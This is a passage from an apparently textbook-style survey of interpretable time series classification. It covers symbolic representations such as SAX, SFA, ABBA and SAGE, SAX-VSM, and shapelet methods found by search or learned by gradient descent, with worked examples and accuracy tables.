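Losing detail can also be useful. Lin and colleagues grouped nine series of three types: a decreasing trend, an upward shift and a very noisy normal state. SAX separated the types correctly because its averaging smoothed out the noise, while the Euclidean distance between the raw series failed on the noisy type.

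### Other alphabets

Symbolic Fourier approximation, or SFA, describes a series as a sum of waves. The real and imaginary parts of a Fourier coefficient determine each wave's height and position, and SFA turns these two numbers into letters. Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues point out in *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* that the same letter has a different meaning at each position in a word. In their illustration, "b" covers values from 0.64 to 1.34 in the third position and from −0.59 to 1.55 in the fourth.

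Such a word would not be readable even with a table of breakpoints. In the z-normalised example, the slowest wave has a real part of −3.94 and an imaginary part of −3.94. Delaying the series by one step changes these to −5.58 and 0. A person looking at the curve sees the same bump slightly later and cannot guess those numbers from it.

The best-known SFA classifiers are BOSS and WEASEL. According to *Scalable Dictionary Classifiers for Time Series Classification*, BOSS combines many models by majority vote, while WEASEL is a single classifier that selects from word counts at many window sizes. WEASEL's linear model makes its arithmetic simple, but it lacks what Lipton calls decomposability because its inputs have no intuitive meaning.

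ABBA, short for adaptive Brownian bridge-based aggregation, keeps the slope. It approximates a series with straight lines, starting a new line when the error becomes too large. It then clusters the lines by length and change in height and gives each cluster a letter. The example series would become two letters, one for a rise of 6 over three steps and one for a fall of 8 over four. A person can read these letters more directly than SAX letters, but needs a key because their meaning comes from the data.

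SAGE, a recent method for supercomputers, also learns its alphabet. Many jobs on a supercomputer share storage, and they slow each other down if they read or write at the same time. Gonthier, Teylo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Actionable Classification of HPC I/O Time Series*, cut each job's data traffic record into windows of five measurements. They cluster the windows first by their pattern of rises and falls, which gives each window a letter, and then by amount of traffic, which gives it a number. "B5" has roughly the same shape as "B2" but more traffic, so the alphabet keeps the level that SAX discards. The numbers are comparable only within a letter, so "A3" and "H3" can stand for different amounts.

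Despite the title, SAGE is a clustering method. The 819,771 traces, from two machines, have no correct labels, so accuracy can't be measured. Gonthier and colleagues scored how well the clusters fitted their members, how distinct they were and how evenly they divided the traces. SAGE or its two-stage variant had the best combined score in three of four comparisons. In a simulation, a scheduler given only the typical trace of each job's cluster reduced the slowdown from shared storage by up to 24%, compared with assigning jobs to storage in rotation. The clusters are evidently useful for scheduling, but nobody tested whether a person could learn anything from the letters.

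### Sliding windows and the bag of patterns

Turning a long series into a single word would average out most of its events. Classifiers therefore slide a window along the series and turn the segment in each window into a word. The bag-of-patterns method counts these words and ignores their order. In its original form, it gives a new series the label of the training series with the most similar counts.

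Overlapping windows can turn what a person would call one pattern into many words. If the example series repeats as a continuous wave, a sliding window of eight points adds eight different words to the bag before the cycle starts again: "bdca", "cdba", "dcab", "dbac", "cabd", "bacd", "abdc" and "acdb".

The counts are also easy to misread. Most programs drop a word that repeats the one before it. In Lin and colleagues' example from a Space Shuttle sensor, one window and the next 401 all became "aabbcc", but the program recorded the word only once. A count therefore doesn't show how long a pattern lasted. Programs also z-normalise each window separately, so a small bump and a large one in the same ECG can produce the same word.

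*Fast, Interpretable, and Deterministic Time Series Classification With a Bag-of-Receptive-Fields* (2023) counts words separately for each channel, so each feature refers to one pattern in one signal. Its words no longer have to come from consecutive points. *A Time-Aware Bag-of-Receptive-Fields for Interpretable Irregular Time Series Classification* (2026) adapts the normalisation to measurements taken at irregular intervals, such as those in hospital records.

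### SAX-VSM: one list of weighted words per class

Senin and Malinchik, in *SAX-VSM*, replace the comparison with single training series by a summary of each class. VSM stands for vector space model, a standard way to compare documents. The method puts all the words from a class's training series into one bag and gives each word a weight known as tf-idf:

weight = log(1 + count in the class) × log(number of classes / number of classes that contain the word)

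Suppose there are two classes, normal and ischaemic, and a word occurs 99 times in ischaemic traces and never in normal ones. With base-10 logarithms, the word's weight for the ischaemic class is 2 × 0.30 = 0.60. If the word also occurs once in a normal trace, the second factor becomes log(2/2) = 0, and the weight is zero for both classes. With only two classes, a single noisy heartbeat in the training data can therefore remove a very informative word from the model.

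To classify a new series, the method counts its words and compares the counts with each class's weights, using the cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ (count × weight) / (length of the count vector × length of the weight vector)

Suppose the ischaemic class has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for three words, and the normal class has 0, 0 and 0.5. A series that contains these words once, twice and once has a similarity of 0.73 to the ischaemic class and 0.41 to the normal one, so SAX-VSM labels it ischaemic. The first two words contribute 0.365 each to the 0.73. This breakdown is exact and simple enough to check with a calculator. Unlike RETAIN's, it doesn't depend on weights from a recurrent network.

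Senin and Malinchik compared the error rates of SAX-VSM with those of other classifiers on 19 datasets. One of these classifiers, a standard baseline at the time, was a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches and compresses the time axis to align two series. SAX-VSM had a lower error rate than this baseline on 11 datasets, a higher rate on six and the same rate on two.

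| Dataset | Nearest neighbour, Euclidean | Nearest neighbour, DTW | Bag of patterns | SAX-VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 46.7% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 3.3% |
| Coffee | 25.0% | 18.0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| ECG200 | 12.0% | 23.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Gun-Point | 8.7% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Lightning7 | 42.5% | 27.4% | 46.6% | 30.1% |
| Swedish Leaf | 21.3% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 25.1% |

The 19 datasets were those with results available for all the competitors. Results as strong as the one on Beef are exceptions. On 85 UCR datasets, Le Nguyen and colleagues reported that SAX-VSM's average accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points higher than ordinary DTW's and 1.8 points lower than that of a tuned version.

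The results also depend on the window length, number of segments and alphabet size. SAX-VSM selects these by trying many combinations on the training data and keeping the most accurate, without considering whether a person would find the resulting words meaningful.

### A linear model over parts of words

Le Nguyen and colleagues use many settings at once instead of searching for the best one. Their method, known as MrSEQL after its software, has three steps.

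1. Convert every series into SAX words with windows of many different lengths. Each word has 16 letters from an alphabet of four.
2. For each window length, search for parts of words that separate the classes.
3. Train a logistic regression, a linear model that adds up one coefficient for each selected string the series contains.

There are about 5.7 billion possible strings of up to 16 letters, far too many to test one by one. A longer string can't occur more often than any shorter string inside it, so the search can calculate a limit on how useful any extension of a string could be and ignore all the extensions if that limit is too low.

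The most accurate version, mtSS-SEQL+LR, uses both SAX and SFA words. On the 85 UCR datasets, its average accuracy was 7.9 percentage points above the tuned DTW baseline, compared with 6.5 points for ResNet, a deep network, and 8.7 points for HIVE-COTE, an ensemble of 38 classifiers.

Le Nguyen and colleagues know of no good way to show a person what an SFA word contributes, so these figures aren't evidence for the accuracy of a readable model. They discuss interpretability only for mtSAX-SEQL+LR, the version restricted to SAX. Among the eight versions they tested, it had an average rank of 2.93 on the seven ECG datasets, compared with 1.71 for the combined version. On six datasets from electrical devices, the SAX version did better, with an average rank of 1.50 compared with 2.67. The effect of leaving out the Fourier words on accuracy therefore depends on the data.

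### From a word back to the curve

A program can record where each word came from and highlight that stretch of the original series. SAX-VSM does this for all words at once. To colour a point, it takes the words whose windows cover that point, adds the weights of those that belong to the series' own class, and subtracts the weights of those from other classes.

Senin and Malinchik tried this on artificial data with three known shapes. A cylinder rises suddenly, stays level and drops suddenly; a bell rises gradually and drops suddenly; and a funnel rises suddenly and drops gradually. The map highlighted these rises and drops. On the Coffee dataset, which contains infrared spectra instead of measurements over time, the two best patterns fell in the regions for chlorogenic acid and caffeine. Chemists had already used these regions to distinguish Arabica from Robusta beans, and the model identified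 them without that information.

The SAX-VSM heat map is less exact than the model it describes. With a window of 42 points, up to 42 words can cover one point, so a strong colour could come from one important word or many minor ones. The map also omits the division by the length of each class's weight vector, so its colours don't add up to the similarity scores. Although SAX-VSM is readable by design, its heat map is an attribution and needs the same checks as any other.

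Le Nguyen and colleagues can highlight shorter stretches because their features are parts of words. One of the datasets they examined was Gun-Point, which records the hand of an actor who either draws a replica gun and aims it or only points a finger. These are four of the ten features they list, all from windows of 53 points:

| String | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| db | 0.062 |
| ddddb | 0.062 |
| bbbbbbbaaa | −0.056 |
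| bbbbbbaaa | −0.061 |

Each letter covers just over three points, so "db" describes about seven. In Lin and colleagues' alphabet, "db" is a sudden fall. But in the diagram Le Nguyen and colleagues use to explain SAX, "a" is the highest band, so "db" would be a sudden rise. Readers therefore need the key to interpret the string.

Every series that contains "ddddb" also contains "db", so the model counts the same event twice and adds 0.124. A reader who saw only the coefficient for "db" would underestimate how much this movement matters. The two negative strings overlap in the same way.

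If a string occurs in two places, the program gives each place half of the string's coefficient. The model checks only whether the string is present, so removing one occurrence wouldn't change the prediction. As in the example with two peaks, the highlighted curve doesn't show that either occurrence alone would be enough.

Le Nguyen and colleagues also tested their method on a practical problem, classifying vertical jumps. Ten people jumped with a motion sensor on one foot, sometimes correctly, sometimes with their legs bent in the air and sometimes with a stumble on landing. The researchers trained the models on data from seven of the people and tested them on data from the other three.

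| Classifier | Error on complete recordings | Error after cropping and resampling |
|---|---|---|
| mtSAX-SEQL+LR | 12.3% | 2.8% |
| WEASEL | Ran out of memory | 1.7% |
| Random forest on hand-made features | 25.1% | 3.9% |
| ResNet | Needs series of equal length | 6.7% |

The test set had only about 180 jumps by three people, so the gap between 2.8% and 1.7% is two jumps. The SAX model's advantage on the complete recordings is more convincing. It is also the more useful result, because cropping a recording to the jump requires someone to decide in advance which part matters.

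An expert in jumping technique examined the highlighted curves. The highlighting showed where the athletes had bent their legs or stumbled, and also marked a difference in the first impact of a landing that the expert hadn't known about. This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion, and it supports the plausibility of the explanations rather than their faithfulness.

### How many words a prediction uses

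A heartbeat of 96 points has 55 positions for a window of 42 points, so SAX-VSM may use up to 55 words to label it. If all of them contributed equally, any three would account for about 5% of the score. Senin and Malinchik display one or two patterns per class, and Le Nguyen and colleagues list ten features for Gun-Point. Neither team reports how much of the total score these account for. The ten Gun-Point coefficients are all between 0.054 and 0.066 in size, so no feature dominates, and features just below the cut-off may matter nearly as much.

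The complete model can be far larger. In an extreme test with a million artificial series per class, SAX-VSM produced 67,324 different words, and the longest class list had 23,569 words with non-zero weights. Ordinary datasets are much smaller, but Senin and Malinchik observed that the lists keep growing as the training set grows. A model of that size is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, even though its arithmetic is simple.

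They see an advantage in having so many words. Each word contributes only a small fraction of the similarity, so the classifier should still work when part of a series is damaged. When they replaced up to half of each test series with noise, SAX-VSM remained more accurate than a nearest-neighbour classifier with Euclidean distance. But the same redundancy makes the model hard to correct. If a cardiologist deletes a word that describes an artefact, the prediction will hardly change, because dozens of words from overlapping windows describe the same artefact.

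## Finding shapelets by search

SAX-VSM bases each prediction on dozens of overlapping words, and a reader has to translate every word back into a curve. A shapelet classifier can base its label on one stretch of one real series, without converting it to symbols. Ye and Keogh (2009) introduced the method in *Time Series Shapelets* with the leaves of two plants that people often confuse, the stinging nettle and the false nettle. They turned the outline of each leaf into a series. Comparing whole outlines did hardly better than guessing, apparently because insect bites and different stem lengths hid the subtle differences in shape. They then searched for the short stretch that best separated the two plants and found the join between stem and leaf, which is almost a right angle in the stinging nettle and much shallower in the false nettle.

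### One pattern, one distance, one threshold

Any run of consecutive points in a training series is a candidate shapelet. To compare a candidate S with a longer series T, a program slides it along the series, computes the Euclidean distance at every position i, and keeps the smallest:

d(S, T) = minᵢ √( Σⱼ (sⱼ − tᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁)² )

If the candidate is 0, 2, 0 and the series is 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, the squared differences at the three possible positions add up to 14, 1 and 13. The best match is therefore the stretch 0, 3, 0, and the distance is √1 = 1.

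The program repeats this for every training series and looks for a distance threshold that separates the classes. It measures how mixed a set of series is by its entropy. If a fraction p of the set D belongs to one class and a fraction q to the other,

I(D) = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

This is 1 bit for an even mixture and 0 if all the series belong to one class. A threshold divides D into a near group D₁ and a far group D₂, which contain fractions f₁ and f₂ of the series. The information gain is the drop in entropy:

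gain = I(D) − ( f₁ I(D₁) + f₂ I(D₂) )

The shapelet is the candidate whose best threshold gives the largest gain. Ye and Keogh use natural logarithms, which make the gains smaller but don't change the ranking.

Suppose a candidate's distances to four series of class A are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1, and its distances to four series of class B are 0.9, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The entropy before the split is 1 bit. A threshold of 0.65, halfway between 0.4 and 0.9, puts three As in the near group and leaves one A and four Bs in the far group. The near group has an entropy of 0 and the far group 0.722, so the gain is 1 − 5/8 × 0.722 = 0.549 bits.

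A threshold of 1.15 gives the same gain, with four As and one B in the near group. *Logical-Shapelets* (Mueen, Keogh and Young, 2011) breaks such ties by choosing the threshold with the larger difference between the two groups' mean distances. The difference is 0.90 for a threshold of 0.65 and 0.75 for 1.15, so the search picks 0.65. The rule then misclassifies the A at 1.1, whereas a threshold of 1.15 would have misclassified the B at 0.9.

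### Reading a shapelet tree

A single shapelet divides the data into two groups. If a group still contains more than one class, the program searches for another shapelet within that group, and the result is a decision tree.

Ye and Keogh's tree uses two shapelets to sort arrowhead outlines into three classes. The first shapelet is the base of a Clovis point, which has no notches and a deeply concave end. The second is the base of an Avonlea point, which has small notches and a shallower curve. If no part of an outline is close enough to the Clovis base but some part is close enough to the Avonlea base, the tree classifies the arrowhead as an Avonlea point. Two anthropologists confirmed that these features distinguish the types.

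| Data | What the shapelets showed | Shapelet tree | Nearest neighbour, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads, 3 classes | Shape of the base | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| Heraldic shields, 3 countries | Semicircular bottom of Spanish shields | 89.9% | 82.9% |
| Gun/NoGun, 2 classes | Dip as the hand comes down | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| Wheat spectra, 7 harvest years | No interpretation offered | 72.6% | 44.1% |

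Gun/NoGun is the Gun-Point dataset from the previous section, and its tree has only one shapelet. If some stretch of the recording is within a distance of 38.94 of the shapelet, the tree predicts that the actor had no gun. The shapelet comes from the end of the movement. When an actor without a gun drops her hand to her side, it swings slightly too far before she corrects it, leaving a dip in the curve. With a gun, she feels for the holster and there is no dip.

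This classifier is strictly ante-hoc, because a person with a calculator could reproduce any of its predictions. But Ye and Keogh had to go back to the original video to learn what the dip meant, since the curve shows only a small trough. The threshold is harder to interpret than the pattern, because 38.94 is not in a physical unit such as centimetres or seconds. A reader would need to see some recordings whose distances fall just above and just below it.

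The Gun/NoGun test set has 150 recordings, according to *Shapelet based time series machine learning*, part of the documentation for the aeon software library, so the method's lead there amounts to three recordings. The wheat result is much stronger evidence for the method's accuracy, but the shapelets don't show why one year's grain differs from another's.

A shapelet marks a difference between the classes in the training data, so a reader can't conclude that it is what an expert would call typical of its class. The search selected the rounded bottom to tell the Spanish and French shields apart because both have right-angled top corners. A shapelet may also stop working if someone adds a new class.

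### Making the search affordable

Trace, a dataset of 200 series with 275 points each, contains 7,480,200 candidates of three or more points. Ye and Keogh estimate that checking them all would take about three days. Even the 100 training heartbeats in ECG200 contain 446,500 candidates. Mueen and colleagues calculate that the work grows with the square of the number of series and the fourth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by 16.

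Ye and Keogh use two shortcuts that don't change the result. Early abandoning stops a distance calculation once it can no longer produce the minimum. In the small example above, the second position gives a sum of 1. At the third position, the first point alone adds 9, so the program can skip the other two.

Entropy pruning drops a candidate before the program has computed all its distances. Suppose there are six series of class A and four of class B, and the best candidate so far has a gain of 0.610 bits. After measuring five of the ten distances for a new candidate, the program calculates the gain for the most favourable case, with all the remaining As at one end and all the remaining Bs at the other. If that gain is only 0.420 bits, the candidate can't beat the current best, and the program skips the other five distances. For 160 simulated lightning signals with 2,000 points each, the full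 search took about five days. Early abandoning halved the time, pruning cut it more than a hundredfold, and the two together cut it about a thousandfold.

Mueen and colleagues made the exact search up to 27 times faster again. They stored running sums that many distance calculations share. They could also skip candidates nearly identical to a poor one, because nearly identical candidates must have similar distances to every series.

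*Fast Shapelets* (Rakthanmanon and Keogh, 2013) gives up the guarantee of finding the best shapelet and searches among SAX words, the strings of letters described in the previous section.

1. Turn every subsequence into a SAX word.
2. Hide a few randomly chosen letters and count which series contain matching words. Repeat this ten times with different letters hidden.
3. Score each word by how much more often it matches series of one class than of the others.
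4. Take the ten best words, go back to the raw subsequences behind them, and choose the one with the largest information gain.

Hiding letters is necessary because two almost identical curves can fall on different sides of a breakpoint. For example, the words "adbac" and "acbac" differ only in their second letter, so they match once the program hides the first two.

On the Wafer dataset, with 1,000 series, this reduced the search from more than 12 hours to 23 seconds and found essentially the same shapelet. Accuracy was about the same as for the exact method on 32 datasets. Rakthanmanon and Keogh left out 13 others because the exact method hadn't finished within 24 hours, so nobody knows how the approximation affects accuracy on the datasets that most need a faster search. Since SAX only narrows the search, the final rule still compares real curves, and readers don't have to decode SAX words.

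### "And" and "or"

A single shapelet can only show whether a pattern is present, not how often it occurs. Mueen and colleagues illustrate this with two cricket umpire signals, recorded by sensors on both wrists. The umpire raises one arm sideways for a "no ball" and both arms for a "wide ball". The same sharp rise appears once in the "no ball" recording and twice in the "wide ball" recording.

Logical shapelets join up to four patterns with "and" or with "or". For "and", the combined distance is the largest of the separate distances, and for "or" it is the smallest. If a recording is 0.3 from one pattern and 0.9 from another, and the threshold is 0.5, it passes an "or" rule and fails an "and" rule. The matches must not overlap, so the program can't count the same part of the recording twice.

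| Classifier | Original test set, 98 signals | New test set, 64 signals from a smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| Single shapelets | 44.9% | 48.4% |
| Logical shapelets | 95.9% | 89.1% |
| Nearest neighbour, DTW | 99.0% | 87.5% |

The experiment used only nine training signals, and Mueen and colleagues chose these two classes because they are easy to confuse. Still, it shows that a more expressive rule can stay readable, since "two sharp rises" is as easy to understand as "one sharp rise".

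### From one shapelet to thousands

*A Shapelet Transform for Time Series Classification* (Lines, Davis and colleagues, 2012) separated the search from the classifier. The program scores all the candidates and, where two from the same series overlap, keeps only the higher-scoring one. It then selects the best k and computes the distance from every series to each of them. Each series, such as a heartbeat, becomes a row of k distances, and any ordinary classifier can learn from the resulting table.

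On Gun/NoGun, Lines and colleagues used 75 shapelets, half the number of points in a recording. A linear support vector machine, which takes a weighted sum of the distances, labelled every test recording correctly, while their version of the shapelet tree reached 89.3%. The more complex classifiers also did better than the tree on average over 26 datasets. Lines and colleagues acknowledge there may be a trade-off, because a tree is easier to understand than a support vector machine.

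A weighted sum of distances is easy to misread. A small distance means the pattern is present, so a positive weight counts the pattern's absence as evidence for the class. Similar shapelets cause a worse problem, because very different weights can give the same score. If two shapelets are almost the same and a series is at distance 0.5 from both, the weight pairs (−2, 0), (−1, −1) and (−5, 3) all contribute −1 to the score. With the last pair, a reader would think the two shapelets are evidence for opposite classes, although they describe the same pattern.

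Guillaume, Vrain and Elloumi (2021), in *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform*, cut 10,000 shapelets at random from the training data instead of searching for good ones. The classifier then learns which are useful. The shapelets are usually "dilated", meaning their points are spaced out. A shapelet of 11 values with a spacing of 4 covers 41 points of the series but skips 30 of them, so a short spike between the compared points has no effect on the distance.

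The method computes three features for each shapelet:

- the smallest distance to the series
- the position of the best match
- the number of positions where the distance is below a threshold

If the distances at five successive positions are 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.4, the minimum distance is 0.1, its position is 5 and the count of matches is 3. Positions 2 and 3 cover nearly the same stretch of the series, so a person would probably see two occurrences instead of three. The position can also mislead, because every series has a best match somewhere, even if nothing in it resembles the shapelet.

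The classifier is a ridge model, a linear model that penalises large weights. It has 30,000 features, so reading the weights at one a minute would take a person 500 hours.

| Model | Shapelets | Features per series | How the label follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Keogh's Gun/NoGun tree | 1 | 1 | Compare one distance with a threshold |
| One logical shapelet | Up to 4 | 1 | Take the largest or smallest distance, then compare |
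| Shapelet transform on Gun/NoGun | 75 | 75 | Weighted sum |
| Random dilated shapelet transform | 10,000 | 30,000 | Weighted sum |

All four models compute their labels from shapelets, so they are all ante-hoc in the loose sense, but only the first two are small enough for a person to work through. Guillaume and colleagues can display the shapelet with the largest weight, or show how the weights are distributed over the three kinds of feature. They call this a "basic interpretation" and say that a more formal framework is a priority for later work.

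The choice of classifier can make a shapelet model hard to interpret. By default, aeon's version of the shapelet transform uses a rotation forest, a group of decision trees that work on mixtures of the distances. According to the documentation, this makes it difficult to trace importance back to individual shapelets.

### Many shapelets that fit equally well

Random search can only work if good shapelets are common, and Gordon, Hendler and Rokach (2012), in *Fast Randomized Model Generation for Shapelet-Based Time Series Classification*, found that they are. Their program tests candidates in random order until quality stops improving. It examined a tiny fraction of the candidates, but its trees were always close in accuracy to those from the full search and often better. In the datasets they analysed, the good shapelets had similar lengths and came from the same part of the series.

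*Ultra-Fast Shapelets for Time Series Classification* (Wistuba, Grabocka and Schmidt-Thieme, 2015) also reports that randomly chosen shapelets matched the accuracy of careful searches. It uses Gun/NoGun to show why good shapelets may be common enough to find by chance. Even if each of the 50 training recordings contains only one good shapelet of 40 points, stretches of 35 to 45 points from the same part of the movement should work about as well, which brings the estimated total to 1,230.

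The five best shapelets that Lines and colleagues found for Gun/NoGun look almost the same as Ye and Keogh's, so the dip doesn't depend on one program's design. However, the ten best form two clusters. One contains the lowering of the arm, and the other contains the raising of the arm when the actor has a gun, perhaps because lifting the prop takes extra movements. Ye and Keogh's tree contains only the lowering. The tree describes its own calculation completely, but a reader who took it as a full account of how the Gun and NoGun movements differ would miss the difference in how the arm is raised.

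Ranking candidates one at a time encourages this kind of omission, because near-copies of the winner fill the top places. Removing overlaps within each series doesn't help if the copies come from different series. *GENDIS* (2019) demonstrates the problem on an artificial dataset with three classes. The shapelets that scored best individually all separated the same class from the other two, and none helped to tell those two apart. The GENDIS method scores whole sets of shapelets instead, and it classified the data perfectly. Bostrom and Bagnall (2015), in *Binary Shapelet Transform for Multiclass Time Series Classification*, judge each shapelet by how well it separates its own class from all the others.

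With few training series, some of the equally good candidates will be meaningless. Suppose eight series of 96 points are pure noise, and someone labels four of them A and four B. These series contain 35,720 candidates. Each candidate matches its own series perfectly, so it separates the labels without error if the three other series with the same label are the next closest. This happens by chance one time in 35, so about 1,000 candidates would reach the maximum gain of 1 bit, and the reader would see only the one picked by the tie-break. Gordon and colleagues saw something similar in real data, where accuracy rose as their program examined more candidates but then began to fall. They attribute the fall to overfitting.

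ECGFiveDays, a dataset of one patient's heartbeats on two different days, may be an example. It has only 23 training beats. Rakthanmanon and Keogh's shapelet covers the T wave, the bump after the main spike, and labels 99.4% of the test beats correctly. A cardiologist told them that a delayed T wave was the only medically significant difference between the two days. Lines and colleagues report 77.5% for their shapelet tree on the same dataset. Nobody has explained the gap, but the two programs use different search methods and length limits, and with so few training beats they could easily have found different shapelets that looked equally good.

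### What the distance leaves out

Most programs z-normalise the shapelet and each stretch separately before comparing them. Mueen and colleagues consider this critical, because tiny differences in scale and offset would otherwise hide any similarity in shape. Afterwards, the distance between the candidate 0, 2, 0 and the stretch 0, 3, 0 falls from 1 to 0. But the stretch 0, 0.01, 0 also becomes identical to the candidate, so a barely visible bump can match a large one, as with SAX words.

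Wistuba and colleagues normalise the whole series once, which preserves the difference between a small bump and a large one in the same recording. Guillaume and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance whether scale matters, so their program normalises a randomly chosen 80% of the shapelets. This is sensible for accuracy, but a reader then has to check whether each shapelet was normalised.

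Noise affects the classification most when it falls in the part of the series that matches the shapelet. If a faulty sensor changes the series 1, 0, 3, 0, 0 to 1, 0, 3, 2, 0, its distance from the candidate 0, 2, 0 without normalisation rises from 1 to 2.24, and with a threshold of 2 the label changes. Damage elsewhere usually has no effect unless it happens to create a closer match, which is why Ye and Keogh's tree correctly classified a badly torn drawing of the shield of Charles II. This also makes the explanation useful in practice, because a doctor who distrusts one part of a trace can see whether the match lies there.

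The smallest distance also doesn't show where the match occurred. An ECG has a small bump before the main spike and a larger one after it. If a normalised shapelet matches both bumps, a classifier that uses only the distance can't distinguish them. It also can't detect whether two patterns occurred in the usual order. *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) criticises existing shapelet methods for losing this information. The position feature in the random dilated shapelet transform restores part of it, but a linear model can't make the effect of one pattern's position depend on whether another pattern is present.

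Lee and colleagues also object to the usual way of explaining a single prediction, which is to draw each shapelet over the series at its best match. The drawn shapelets often overlap, and some fit the series badly. A shapelet that fits badly can still affect the prediction, since a large distance contributes to a weighted sum just as a small one does, but drawing it highlights a stretch of the curve that doesn't contain the pattern.

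INSHAPE avoids the overlaps by cutting each series into segments and selecting the ones that matter for that series. It sets the rest to zero, so the selected segments keep their places. A convolutional network then predicts the label from them. The reader can see separate segments of the actual series but can't follow how the network combines them, unlike in a model that compares one distance with one threshold.

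## Learning shapelets by gradient descent

A search can only find shapelets that already exist as stretches of the training series. *Learning Time-Series Shapelets* (Grabocka et al., 2014) removed this restriction by treating a shapelet as a row of free numbers, which training adjusts in the same way as the weights of a neural network. The method is usually known as LTS.

### From a distance to a gradient

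Gradient descent changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the classifier's error, so every step from the series to the label needs a usable gradient. Lipiński, in *Time Series Classification with Shapelets*, a set of lecture notes, gives the full calculation. The program slides a shapelet of L points along the series and computes the mean squared difference at each position j:

Dⱼ = (1/L) Σₗ (xⱼ₊ₗ₋₁ − sₗ)²

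A search would keep the smallest of these values. But the minimum has no gradient at the point where the best match jumps from one position to another, so LTS uses a soft minimum, an average that gives most of the weight to the smallest distances:

M = Σⱼ Dⱼ exp(αDⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(αDⱼ)

The user sets α to a negative number. For the shapelet 0, 2, 0 and the series 1, 0, 3, 0, 0 from the previous section, the three distances are 4.67, 0.33 and 4.33. With α = −1, the soft minimum is 0.46. With α = −100, the default in the Python library pyts, it is practically identical to the true minimum of 0.33. In *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series*, Kidger, Morrill and Lyons (2020) consider the soft minimum unnecessary because the ordinary minimum has a gradient almost everywhere.

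A linear model adds up the distances to all the shapelets, ŷ = w₀ + Σₖ wₖMₖ, and the logistic function converts this logit into a probability p. For a series with label y, which is 1 or 0, the loss is

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) + λ Σₖ wₖ²

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. If the soft minimum is close to the true one, the gradient for point l of shapelet k is

(p − y) × wₖ × (2/L) × (sₗ − xₗ)

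where xₗ is the matching point in the closest stretch of the series.

Suppose w₀ is 1, the shapelet's weight is −2, and the series belongs to class 1. The closest stretch is 0, 3, 0, at a distance of 0.33, so the logit is 0.33 and p is 0.58. The gradient for the shapelet's middle point is (0.58 − 1) × (−2) × (2/3) × (2 − 3) = −0.56. With a learning rate of 0.5, the middle point rises from 2 to 2.28, closer to the 3 in the series. If we ignore the penalty, the same update changes w₀ to 1.21 and the weight to −1.93, and p rises to 0.71.

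If the same series belonged to class 0, the gradient would be +0.78 and the middle point would fall to 1.61, further from the series. Training therefore moves a shapelet closer to some series and further from others.

Grabocka reported statistically significant gains for LTS over 13 other methods on 28 datasets. LTS learns all its shapelets together, so they can complement each other, whereas a search that ranks candidates one at a time tends to return near-copies. LTS also needs much less computation than the full search. Doubling the length of the series multiplies the computation by four for LTS and by 16 for the full search.

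Wistuba and colleagues, who also worked on LTS, warn that its accuracy depends heavily on the initial shapelets. According to *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016), LTS finds these by clustering segments of the training series with k-means.

### Shapes that occur nowhere in the data

Nothing in the loss requires a shapelet to resemble a real series. Suppose every trace is flat except for one peak, of height 1 in class A and 2 in class B. A search would return a real peak, such as 0, 2, 0. But the shapelet 0, 10, 0 also separates the classes perfectly, at a distance of 27 from class A and 21.3 from class B.

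The unreal shapelet, with its peak of 10, separates the classes by 5.67, compared with 0.33 for the real peak, so the classifier can reach the same probabilities with a weight 17 times smaller. The loss penalises large weights but not strange shapes, so the unreal shapelet has the lower loss.

This model would still be faithful, because it compares every trace with that shape. But a doctor who concluded that class B traces contain a peak of 10 would be wrong about all of them.

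Kidger and colleagues tested ordinary learned shapelets on PenDigits, a dataset of handwritten digits that records each pen movement at eight points. The shapelets classified 97.5% of the digits correctly. For each digit, they drew the most important shapelet over the most similar training example. The digits 0 and 1 shared a shapelet, and for 1, 5, 6, 7 and 9 the most similar example was a different digit. Only the shapelets for 3 and 4 looked like distinctive parts of their digits, and the rest looked like little more than noise.

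### Keeping shapelets close to real data

*Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization* (Wang, Emonet and colleagues, 2019) uses a second network to make the shapelets realistic. Its model, AI-PR-CNN, is a one-layer convolutional network whose filters serve as shapelets.

1. Adjust the classifier so that it labels the training series correctly.
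2. Adjust the second network, the discriminator, so that it gives high scores to real stretches of series and low scores to shapelets.
3. Adjust the shapelets to raise their scores.

On 85 UCR datasets, AI-PR-CNN had an average accuracy of 76%, compared with 77% for LTS. The same network without the discriminator reached 80%, so making the shapelets realistic lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Adding the discriminator reduced accuracy from 77% to 40% on Adiac, which has 37 classes, but raised it from 89% to 92% on ECG200. LTS is also a weak baseline on some datasets. On OliveOil, which has four classes, its accuracy was only 17%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

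The 2019 paper used pictures to assess how closely its shapelets resembled real data. In *Adversarial Regularization for Explainable-by-Design Time Series Classification*, Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2020) measured this resemblance for a later version of the model, using the average distance from each shapelet to the closest segment of a real time series. The improvement over LTS was modest for a method designed to produce realistic shapelets. The new shapelets were closer to real data on 48 datasets, further away on 33 and equally close on four.

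Kidger and colleagues use a simpler and more direct penalty, which needs no second network:

γ Σₖ minₙ (distance from shapelet k to series n)

Each shapelet only has to be close to one training series, as it would be if found by search. On PenDigits, every digit had its own shapelet, which closely matched a real example of that digit, and accuracy was 97.3%. The shapelets for 5 and 6 were both loops, and the model told them apart by the direction in which people draw them, which the researchers hadn't known it would do. Requiring this resemblance to real examples barely reduced accuracy on this dataset, though the researchers judged the resemblance only by eye. They also chose γ by looking at test accuracy, so their accuracy figures are slightly optimistic.

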